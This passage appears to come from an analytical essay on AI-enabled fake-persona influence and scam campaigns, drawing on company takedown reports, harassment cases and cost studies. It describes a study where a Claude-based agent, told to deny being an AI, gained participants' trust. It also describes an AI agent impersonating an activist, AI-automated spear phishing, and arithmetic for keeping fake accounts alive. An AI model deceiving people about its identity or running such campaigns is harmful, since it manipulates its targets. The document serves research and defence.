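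The losses also do not show how much the fake members contributed, since a persuasive "professor" might have taken as much money alone. In one scheme that OpenAI disrupted, a fake dating agency for Indonesian men used an AI chatbot as its receptionist, then passed each man to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The agency's platform displayed a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating invented clients on completing their tasks, but these clients never spoke to the victims. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements, not the AI text, were a key reason people engaged with the scheme.

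### A week with an AI companion

Romance-baiting scammers take large sums with only one persona. They spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI could build the relationship. The paper reports one of the few controlled studies in which an AI hid its identity from the same people for days.

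Twenty-two participants, most from a university community, each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

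Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one overall (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, and the difference in perceived reliability was not statistically significant. Participants sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Forty-six per cent complied with the AI's request about the app, and 18 per cent complied with the human's.

With 22 participants, those shares amount to about ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. Because the same people faced both requests, an exact test for paired answers puts the difference past the usual 5 per cent threshold only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game for the human and a productivity tool for the AI, and some people may have found the productivity tool more useful. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out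 before the end, for reasons the researchers said were unrelated to the study.

The human partners were a weak comparison for the AI. They came from a university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work, whereas scam workers have months of practice and often face violence if they miss a quota. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an AI can win a stranger's trust over a week than that it can outperform a professional. Participants described the AI as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". An operator with six accounts could give the target such attention from all of them at once, but the target might find six attentive strangers alarming rather than pleasant.

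Some participants grew suspicious during the week, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted an excuse. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it blamed its own forgetfulness and the conversation continued. But once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It is also much easier to choose between two partners when one is known to be fake than to suspect a friend without any prompting. Either way, warning the councillor that one of her new correspondents was fake might help her identify the fake more than weeks of reading their messages without a warning.

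The experiment measures only the middle of a campaign. Exposure was guaranteed, and installing an app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. Real scam organizations still divide the work at a similar point. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 they interviewed about AI after mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, and senior human staff took over to extract the money.

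### Harassment of dissidents

*34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release about a complaint filed in April 2023, describes the best-documented attempt to silence critics with fake accounts. Prosecutors allege that a police task force in Beijing created thousands of fake personas to promote the government and attack its critics. They say headquarters had a standing order against one critic, "Victim-1", and that the accounts sent him death threats and demanded that American authorities arrest him. The officers remain at large, and China rejects the accusations.

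A Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2023) describes one staged exchange from the complaint. An account under the name of a man from the Philippines posted a video mocking an unnamed exile in New York. Three other accounts, with English names, then agreed that the exile was disgusting, a liar and overdue for prison. One officer allegedly posted about Victim-1 on Facebook 120 times. Bloomberg found that the surviving accounts had very few followers, and that one that abused an executive resembling Mark Zuckerberg had none.

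Victim-1 closely matches the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui, whom American prosecutors arrested on fraud charges in March 2023. The campaign had sought this outcome, but the arrest doesn't show that the campaign worked, because nothing in the press release or the Bloomberg report links the posts to it.

Targets describe being distressed more than being silenced. O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon interviewed several of them for *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation*, a 2023 CNN investigation. Trolls mocked and threatened participants in an online meeting that the activist Chen Pokong was hosting, and he was thrown out of it. Researchers at Clemson University found more than 12,000 tweets attacking the journalist Jiayang Fan under a single hashtag. Jiajun Qiu, who runs a pro-democracy YouTube channel, said that he lived in fear every day. Someone had sent him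 an email telling him to find another church for the safety of the other worshippers. The exiled writer Deng Yuwen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that he was angry and could do nothing about the attacks, but that they proved he was important enough to attack.

All four were still speaking in public when reporters met them. This is poor evidence that harassment fails to silence people, because a dissident who has given up is much less likely to give an interview. Fan also thought the attacks were meant to frighten others who might speak out, and their silence would not be visible in her own case.

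Some operators tried to influence whoever controlled the target's access to an audience, rather than the target. The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described such a campaign against the dissident Hui Bo. The user said that fake accounts abused Hui on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and that dozens of others copied his name and picture so that people searching for him would find them instead. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name returned the copies.

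In an earlier case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that conspirators created accounts in dissidents' names to make memorial meetings for the Tiananmen Square massacre look like gatherings of terrorists or child abusers. The video-meeting company's employee in China then used the resulting complaints to press its American executives to act. Neither this scheme nor the one on X required deceiving the dissidents themselves. They depended on misleading the company's executives and, in a sense, X's moderation system.

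AI's part in the harassment is unclear. The 2023 complaint concerns police officers typing in shifts. The ChatGPT user mentioned Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, but used ChatGPT mainly to edit status reports. The posts that OpenAI traced did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user also claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the activist Jie Lijian. Such posts did circulate in August 2023, and ordinary image editing was enough to make them.

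One attempt resembles the quarry campaign more closely than the cases above, because its operators used varied, invented personas and AI-written text to encourage one person rather than frighten them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June threat report that also covers the insults for Li Ying, describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They wanted a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about America's "dark side", and asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber encouraging this. OpenAI had apparently not seen the tactic before, and does not say whether the messages persuaded anyone.

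### What the successes have in common

Most of the people who gave in already had some need or strain that the operator could use. Collin had more work than he could manage. ASIC suspects that investment scammers target Australians close to retirement, who have savings to invest. Operators also contribute to this pattern by choosing whom to pursue. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam workers ask early on about job, family, hobbies and investments, concentrate on people who seem lonely and well off, and drop those who rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. Saayman is an exception, since his account suggests no strain beyond the ordinary wish to be courteous to a business contact.

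The decisive requests were small and concrete. Saayman had to install one item. Collin had to give more responsibility to someone whose work he had been checking for months. Even the large losses began with small steps, such as joining a group or making a first payment that seemed to earn a profit, and romance-baiting scammers often let victims withdraw real money early on. None of these people had to give up a conviction. The councillor's vote is harder to get because it is a single public act that goes against the way she currently leans. A smaller request, such as a visit to the site or a delay until the company produces new figures, might work better.

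Taking time helped the attackers, but how long they took varied widely. The Axios campaign took two weeks, and the XZ Utils campaign took eight months from the first complaint to Tan's direct access. Proofpoint found that some parts of TA453 chat with targets for weeks, while another usually sends its harmful link in the first email. Patience may be most useful when the target can judge the persona's work. Collin could, so the operator behind Jia Tan had to spend months doing good programming work.

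In most of these cases, the target might have exposed the scheme by asking someone outside it. An expert can look up a journalist on the publication's website. In a small town, the councillor could ask at the school whether anyone remembers the retired teacher. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, advises investors to look up promoters in its public register and notes that many brokerage firms forbid their staff to do business in encrypted chat groups. Scammers try to prevent such checks by moving the conversation to private apps, and one group that OpenAI disrupted drafted fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that her persona worked in the beauty industry because most men would not ask about the details. Collin had fewer ways to check, since nobody could vouch for Jia Tan or expose him, and the patches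 were good.

The features these successes share may be just as common among failures. The academic who stopped answering TA453 also received a small request from several apparently respectable people over a couple of weeks. To find out which features matter, researchers would need to compare the successes with failed attempts, and hardly anyone collects records of those.

### The cases nobody reports

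Failed attempts seldom enter the public record, and some successes also stay out of it because the target never discovers them. Suppose that a share *s* of campaigns succeed, that a share *a* of the successes become public, and that a share *b* of the failures do. Then:

success rate among public cases = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of campaigns succeed, and half of the successes but only 1 per cent of the failures become public, then 72 per cent of the public cases are successes. If the targets of successful campaigns never find out, the public record contains only failures, however often the method works. Nobody knows what share of successes or failures becomes public for any of the campaigns described here, so these cases can't show the true success rate.

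The value of *a* also depends on what the operator wants. Stolen money and malicious code leave evidence that somebody has a reason to look for, but a changed opinion leaves none. This may be why nearly all documented successes are thefts or break-ins, and no public case shows a group of fake accounts changing one person's political view. Such cases may be rare because the method is weak, or they may exist but nobody has looked for them. Freund examined XZ Utils because the software misbehaved. If the operator had only wanted Collin to step down, the complaints from Kumar and Ens would still seem to come from two impatient users.

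## What takedown reports show about reach and effect

Takedown reports cover some of the failed campaigns that would otherwise go unreported. Companies remove networks because the accounts are fake, whether or not the accounts have persuaded anyone, so their reports include many operations that hardly anybody noticed. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and X described more than twenty networks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. One investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Another began with a tip from OpenAI, and most of the others began with Anthropic's own monitoring. The investigators banned the accounts, identified who was behind them as far as they could, and searched the open web for the resulting posts.

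AI companies and platforms see different parts of an operation. Anthropic's staff can read an operator's plans before any post appears, but once the operation goes live they depend on public sources and on what other companies share. Meta's staff can count a page's Facebook followers. They can't see the instructions that produced its posts or its audience on Telegram, and neither company asks readers what they believe.

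A campaign's measured reach can depend greatly on the platform, as it did for one promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the institute. The institute disputed press coverage of these findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Meta then investigated and removed 24 accounts and pages. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) puts their following at about 200 on Facebook and 200 on Instagram, after about $6,400 spent on advertising. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that the operation's Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers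 each.

### What the companies count

The number of accounts removed is the easiest figure to publish and the least useful for judging influence. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected were Chinese. Only 200 of them had posted about the electricity that American data centres use, the subject that drew news coverage of the removal. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no figures for reach or engagement and did not explain what the other accounts were doing.

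Follower counts are closer to an audience. Meta's report gives them for twelve networks that it removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

| Origin | Main audience | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Followers of Facebook pages | Followers on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Eight countries, including France and Iran | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain | France and French-speaking Africa | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
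| Iran | Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Iran | United States | 35 | – | 79,400 |
| Russia | Eastern Europe, Middle East, Africa | 41 | 64,600 | – |
| Russia | Armenia and its diaspora | 51 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and three other African countries | 48 | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Russia | Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | – |
| Russia | Moldova, United States, Ukraine, Africa | 144 | 8,000 | 900 |
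| Russia | European Union and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 | – |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Europe and the United States | 88 | – | 500 |
| Russia (the Burke Institute) | France and other Western countries | 24 | 200 | 200 |

The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to how many followers it has. The operators in Ukraine and Bulgaria ran 88 accounts and had about 500 followers, while an Iranian group with 35 accounts had 79,400. All twelve networks used generative AI in some form, from profile photographs to automated production of text and video, so AI alone can't explain why some did so much better than others.

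Some of the followers may be fake. The Israeli network, which Meta thinks worked for several clients, used automated accounts to write AI-generated comments under its own posts. Even if all the accounts Meta removed were followers, they would make up less than half a per cent of the 248,000 on Instagram, but the operators could have got other fake followers elsewhere. Meta doesn't estimate how many of the followers were real people, or how many of those saw any particular post.

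Views and likes measure readership more closely, but operators can fake them too. Anthropic describes a company in Istanbul that managed about a thousand fake X accounts for use in Malaysian politics. Its software let the user choose how many fake views to send to an account, and one request was for a million views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The software recorded view counts in the millions for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those counts.

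Genuine engagement can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI (2025) followed up on an operation that published videos with an AI newsreader. Its 56 TikTok videos averaged 105 likes, and their view counts ranged from 87 to 63,300. Fifty YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. Viewers who liked a video may have already agreed with it, and others may have watched for only a few seconds. Takedown reports have no control group, so they can't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

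### Grading how far an operation spreads

OpenAI and Anthropic grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote the kill chain described earlier, designed the scale for the Brookings Institution. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains the lowest and highest categories, and the grades that companies gave in 2026 provide examples of most of those between.

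| Category | What qualifies | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays within one community or platform | Posts in praise of a Kenyan minister |
| Two | It appears on several platforms without reaching real communities | The Malaysian fake accounts |
| Three | It appears on several platforms and shows some signs of a genuine audience | The Burke Institute |
| Four | News outlets or broadcasters carry it | A radio station in the Central African Republic |
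| Five | A public figure responds to it | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | It leads to a policy response, violence or other concrete action | None of the operations described here |

Anthropic gave one of the nine operations a Four, three a Three, three a Two and one a One. It did not grade the ninth, in which employees of Russian state media used Claude as an editorial assistant.

Grades on this six-point scale are inconsistent enough that a difference of one category doesn't mean much. A one-man operation in Bangladesh that produced at least 300 invented news stories got a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The Malaysian operation also used several platforms but got a Two. In 2024, OpenAI gave the AI newsreader operation a Three, largely because it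 appeared to have partnerships with other organizations.

A bigger problem is that the scale measures spread, which a campaign against one person doesn't need. The complaints to Lasse Collin stayed on one software project's mailing list, so they would have been a One for the 21 months before anyone found the backdoor. The quarry campaign would also be a One while it lasted. If the councillor then voted for the quarry and somebody traced her vote to the six accounts, the grade could jump straight to Six.

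### The highest grades

None of the five influence operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above Two. In June 2026, OpenAI gave a One to a campaign, probably run from China, that criticized American tariffs and technology policy on X. Most of its posts got little or no response. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* rated a Russian operation Five and an Iranian one Four. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, this was the first time OpenAI had reported campaigns it considered high-impact.

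Neither operation earned its grade through large numbers of fake accounts. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and published almost 100 pieces in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. They also circulated a fake recording about a shutdown of La Paz's water supply, and the Bolivian government issued a denial.

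NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the Russians reached a politician. By their own account, they posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

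OpenAI found that operations that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. To place a story, an operator has to persuade someone useful, such as an editor or a head teacher, so the operations with the widest reach may be better evidence about persuading individuals than the networks with thousands of accounts. The website Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. A request to publish an article is small and easy to grant, like the requests that succeeded against Collin and Saayman.

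This evidence doesn't give a success rate, though, because we don't know how many pitches editors turned down. At least one outlet, the American site Daily Kos, lets anyone post in its community section without review, so posting there didn't require an editor's approval. The Iranian articles attracted few comments or reactions, so publication didn't guarantee readers. The Bolivian denial shows that officials heard about the recording and took it seriously, but not that the public believed it.

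### What operators say about their own success

Operators sometimes describe their results, but they have reasons to exaggerate them. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors, and OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had not caused. Staff who have to justify their wages have a reason to do this, and so do companies that sell influence. The Istanbul firm described its product in its documents as a "military-grade" system for political operations, but Anthropic saw no evidence that the firm's material had spread into any real community.

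The company IntelEye, by contrast, downplayed its results. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 New York Times investigation, which reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. American officials told the Times that agents built on Chinese open-weight models had opened accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. The officials considered this one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign.

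One of the two Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the investigation, it ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the newspaper that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to AI agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement with other posts, and Sellek said they had little success. He denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

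The two figures are the most useful part of this statement, because operators rarely reveal how many of their accounts fail. The claim of little success is harder to assess, because a company that denies trying to influence anyone also has a reason to say it influenced nobody. Posting on both sides of an election would fit a test, but it would also fit a firm that has several clients or wants to inflame an argument. Even if Sellek is right, the agents' task was to raise engagement, so their failure is weak evidence about what they could do in a conversation with one person.

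Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system better suited to campaigns against individuals. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the documents suggest that GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Lawfare, whose podcast *Scaling Laws* discussed the documents (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), says they reveal a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas.

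An operator would need both a profile of the target and lasting personas to surround one person with fake accounts. GoLaxy's internal documents may mix what the company has built with what it hopes to sell. There appears to be no public evidence that a GoLaxy persona changed the mind of anyone the company had profiled, and the experiments on personalization suggest that profiles alone would make a message little more persuasive.

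### Operations against named people

A network of accounts that defended the chip company Nvidia directed much of its effort at named critics. *Model Republic*, a publication of the campaign group The Midas Project, identified more than 400 apparent sock puppets in its November 2026 article *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*. The accounts had posted thousands of times on the subject over the previous year on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They generally opposed limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, and they defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after a damaging press report about him.

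Their most frequent target was Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for limits on chip sales. Dozens of the accounts replied to him more than 100 times in about a year. One told him he was "incredibly loud but no substance". Others insulted members of Congress from both parties.

A hundred replies in a year is about two a week, which a person with a large public following could easily overlook. Much of the work was also crude. Six accounts made the same argument in Huang's defence in nearly the same words, and one posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. The insults seem unlikely to persuade McGuire. The operators may have wanted to discourage him or influence other readers, but *Model Republic* reports no evidence that he or any of the lawmakers changed position or stopped speaking out.

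Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them, which supports the claim that the accounts exist. *Model Republic* traces them to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed down, but no other investigation appears to have confirmed that link or established who paid for the posts. Independent confirmation would be valuable because the publisher is a campaign group with its own views on the AI industry.

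Anthropic's report describes operations that came much closer to their targets. In one, a group that Anthropic links to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. The agent then impersonated him, copying his style, in live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize AI was involved. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

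This is one of the few known cases in which an AI posed as a particular person's acquaintance to influence that person's politics. Anthropic graded the operation a Two because the material spread mainly through the movement's own media and accounts. The grade doesn't measure what happened in the private conversations. Anthropic has the operators' side of this work but does not report whether any contacts changed their views.

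In another case, an operator working in Chinese, possibly a contractor for state security, tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The operator spoke no Arabic. Over several days of conversations, Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in and advised the operator. It refused some other requests, including one for large numbers of fake personas. Anthropic treats the case as surveillance and gave it no Breakout grade. It doesn't report that anyone agreed to become an informant.

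Other operators prepared to approach individuals, but there is no sign that they did. One, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, journalists, and United Nations experts who had criticized the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached their intended readers.

How platforms classify abuse may also keep campaigns against individuals out of the main record. Meta defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as an effort to manipulate public debate, and lists it separately from "brigading" and "mass reporting", which are often meant to silence people. Brigading is coordinated harassment through repeated messages or mass comments, and mass reporting is the abuse of complaint systems to get someone's account or posts removed. A count of only the networks in the table above will miss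 many campaigns of the kind dissidents describe.

### Effects on people who saw fake accounts

Two American studies measured the attitudes of people who had encountered fake accounts, something takedown reports leave out. Both examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter. People ran these accounts before modern chatbots existed.

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact on the Political Attitudes and Behaviors of American Twitter Users in Late 2017*, Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans on Twitter twice, a month apart, and compared those who had interacted with the agency's accounts with those who had not. They found no evidence that interaction substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. People who interacted with the accounts tended to be frequent users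 with a strong interest in politics and mostly like-minded networks, so they may already have held their views too firmly for the accounts to have much effect.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 presidential election by combining a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans with data on the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans. Posts from American politicians and news media far outnumbered the Russian ones.

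Neither study assigned exposure at random, so unmeasured differences between people who were exposed and people who weren't could have hidden a small effect. But an effect large enough to matter nationally would probably have shown up in the data. The two studies and the low engagement described in most takedown reports are good evidence that mass campaigns by fake accounts usually fail to change minds.

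Takedowns account for some of the failures. Anthropic says most of the material it found drew little or no authentic engagement, but also that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. A French advertising agency, for example, had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Few real people responded to the articles Anthropic examined, but it's impossible to know how many would have after another year.

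According to DiResta, generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns even if their effect on opinion remains in doubt. The 2026 reports and *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the research company Graphika, are mostly evidence about production rather than persuasion. *Cheap Tricks* found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025).

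For a campaign with only six accounts, quality matters more than quantity. The operator in the Syrian case could hold conversations in a dialect they did not speak. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write articles that legitimate outlets would publish, which would have been much harder a few years ago.

### Why an average can miss one person

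A campaign that completely changes one person's mind has almost no effect on an average. If one of 1,500 people in a survey moves from 0 to 100 on an agreement scale, the average changes by

100 / 1,500 ≈ 0.07 points

No survey of that size could detect such a small change, and even a researcher who noticed the one large shift could not tell it from an ordinary change of mind. Effects are also harder to detect because exposure is concentrated among a few users. In a sample of 1,500, the one per cent with the most exposure are only about 15 people. Eady and colleagues compared people with different amounts of exposure, so they might have noticed if all 15 had moved a long way in the same direction, but not if only one or two had been affected.

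The 15 are also a poor guide to how the councillor would react. They were mostly committed partisans reading posts they already agreed with, and the Russian accounts wrote for a general audience. The councillor leans against the position of the six accounts, which write specifically for her. Their posts could change her views more, because she has more room to move, or less, because she has more reason to resist.

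The failure of mass campaigns is weaker evidence than it first appears that campaigns against one person also fail, particularly if the mass campaigns failed for lack of exposure. None of this is evidence that campaigns against one person succeed. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that lack of exposure was the problem, because chatbots change opinions in conversation and most fake accounts never get anyone into one. The results from Twitter are therefore probably a better guide to what happens when the target is an executive who ignores strangers than when it is a councillor who answers every resident.

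Platforms could improve on this evidence because they have records of which users a network singled out, whether those users replied, and whether they posted less or closed their accounts afterwards. Comparing them with similar users whom the network left alone would give a rough measure of silencing, the aim that is easiest to detect in these records. To measure changes of belief, someone would still have to ask the targets, while keeping their identities private.

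## What a campaign costs

Takedown reports rarely include a campaign's budget. Researchers have estimated some of the costs by buying fake accounts and engagement, and by timing how long people and AI take to study a target and write to them. Their figures cover most of what the quarry operator would have to pay for: accounts, replacements for those that platforms remove, text, research on the councillor and some of the human supervision. The cost of getting the councillor's attention is the hardest to estimate.

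### Accounts and bought engagement

Platforms usually check a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and grey-market vendors sell these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The global average was about $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

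When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 per cent of the time with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a $0.26 verification costs between $0.29 and $1.24 per working account.

Account prices rise with demand. In the month before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. That increase might matter to someone buying 100,000 accounts, but it would make little difference to the quarry operator, who needs only six.

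Finished accounts can be even cheaper. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report from NATO's strategic communications research centre in Riga, give average prices for 2025:

| Platform | Price of one fake account (euro cents) | Share of fake accounts removed within five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
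| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% |

An Instagram account can sell for less than a cent, a fraction of the average price of a verification, so vendors probably register such accounts in bulk wherever verification is cheapest. These accounts lack the history and friends that the retired teacher needs, and neither source gives a price for an account with a believable past. Many cheap accounts also don't work. IntelEye's co-founder said that about nine in ten of the 10,000 accounts his company bought were unusable.

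Likes and comments are just as cheap. Between September and November 2025, the Riga researchers bought engagement for 126 harmless posts written for the test. They report paying €252 for 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. They give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the two totals may be a mistake. The breakdown for the advertising test lists 17,442 comments for €121, or about 0.7 cents each. In 2019, the same centre, NATO StratCom COE, paid €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. The packages differ, but comments have probably become much cheaper.

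Thousands of comments would be useless to the quarry operator, because the councillor knows roughly how many people live in the town. A few fake likes for the birdwatcher would cost almost nothing and could attract real ones.

### Replacing removed accounts

The removal rates in the table describe the 30,011 accounts that delivered the engagement. Across the seven platforms the average was 50.4 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in 2024. If a platform removes a share *r* of accounts, an operator who wants *n* of them to survive must start with:

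accounts needed = *n* / (1 − *r*)

The operator would need to start with about 10 accounts on Facebook or 33 on X to have six left after five weeks. At the prices above, the 33 accounts on X would cost 43 cents.

However, a new account can't replace a persona that the target already knows. If Facebook removes the retired teacher's account in the third week, the operator loses the thank-you message and every exchange since. At Facebook's removal rate, the chance that six particular accounts all survive for five weeks is 0.61⁶, or about 5 per cent. On Instagram it is about 23 per cent.

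These figures assume that each removal is independent, but platforms often remove connected accounts together. They also come from accounts that sold likes in bulk, and a persona that posts twice a week may look less suspicious. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also created a few accounts to publish their test posts, and these were closer to personas. After two months, Bluesky had removed all of them and X had removed two of four. But those accounts had received thousands of fake likes and followers, which the quarry operator would have no reason to buy.

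### Writing the messages

Before chatbots, operators paid people to write. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda offices to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post written by hand therefore cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. An AI model could produce one for between $0.0006 and $0.024, but someone usually had to check it. Musser models the cost of a usable post as:

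cost per usable post = (*w* / (*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *IC* is the cost of running the model, and *p* is the share of AI posts that are good enough to use. Checking a post is *α* times faster than writing one. Suppose a human-written post costs $0.44, checking is five times faster than writing, and the model costs one cent per post. If 80 per cent of the AI posts are usable, each usable one costs about $0.12. If only 25 per cent are usable, each costs about $0.39, slightly less than a human-written post. Musser puts the largest likely saving at about 70 per cent.

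That saving is small for a single target. If the six accounts publish 200 posts and replies in five weeks, writing them by hand costs $88 and using AI costs about $25. An operator who spent $1,000 learning to use a model would have to publish about 2,300 posts to recover the money, even if nobody had to check the model's output.

AI saves more money when the messages have to be good. Propaganda offices paid for quantity, and a writer on a quota of 20 comments an hour would probably not impress the councillor. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the best performers in their persuasion tournament bonuses averaging about £8 per conversation, and these people still moved opinions less than AI did. The bonuses were set to bring out the performers' best work, so they don't reflect a market wage. But Chen and colleagues spent only about five cents per conversation running their chatbot, so skilled human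 persuaders would cost much more than AI even at a small fraction of the £8.

### Studying the target

The best measurements of profiling costs come from research on spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive email for a particular person, usually to make them click a link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) argued that AI-written emails lowered the revenue an attacker needed to make a profit, but it left automated research on the targets for later work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that both researched its targets and wrote the emails. The test involved 101 people, mostly recruited around universities.

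The researchers first timed themselves on four targets. Finding public information about one person took them about 23 minutes, and writing an email took another 10. The AI system did both for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88 per cent of participants and described the wrong person for 4 per cent. Participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to identify.

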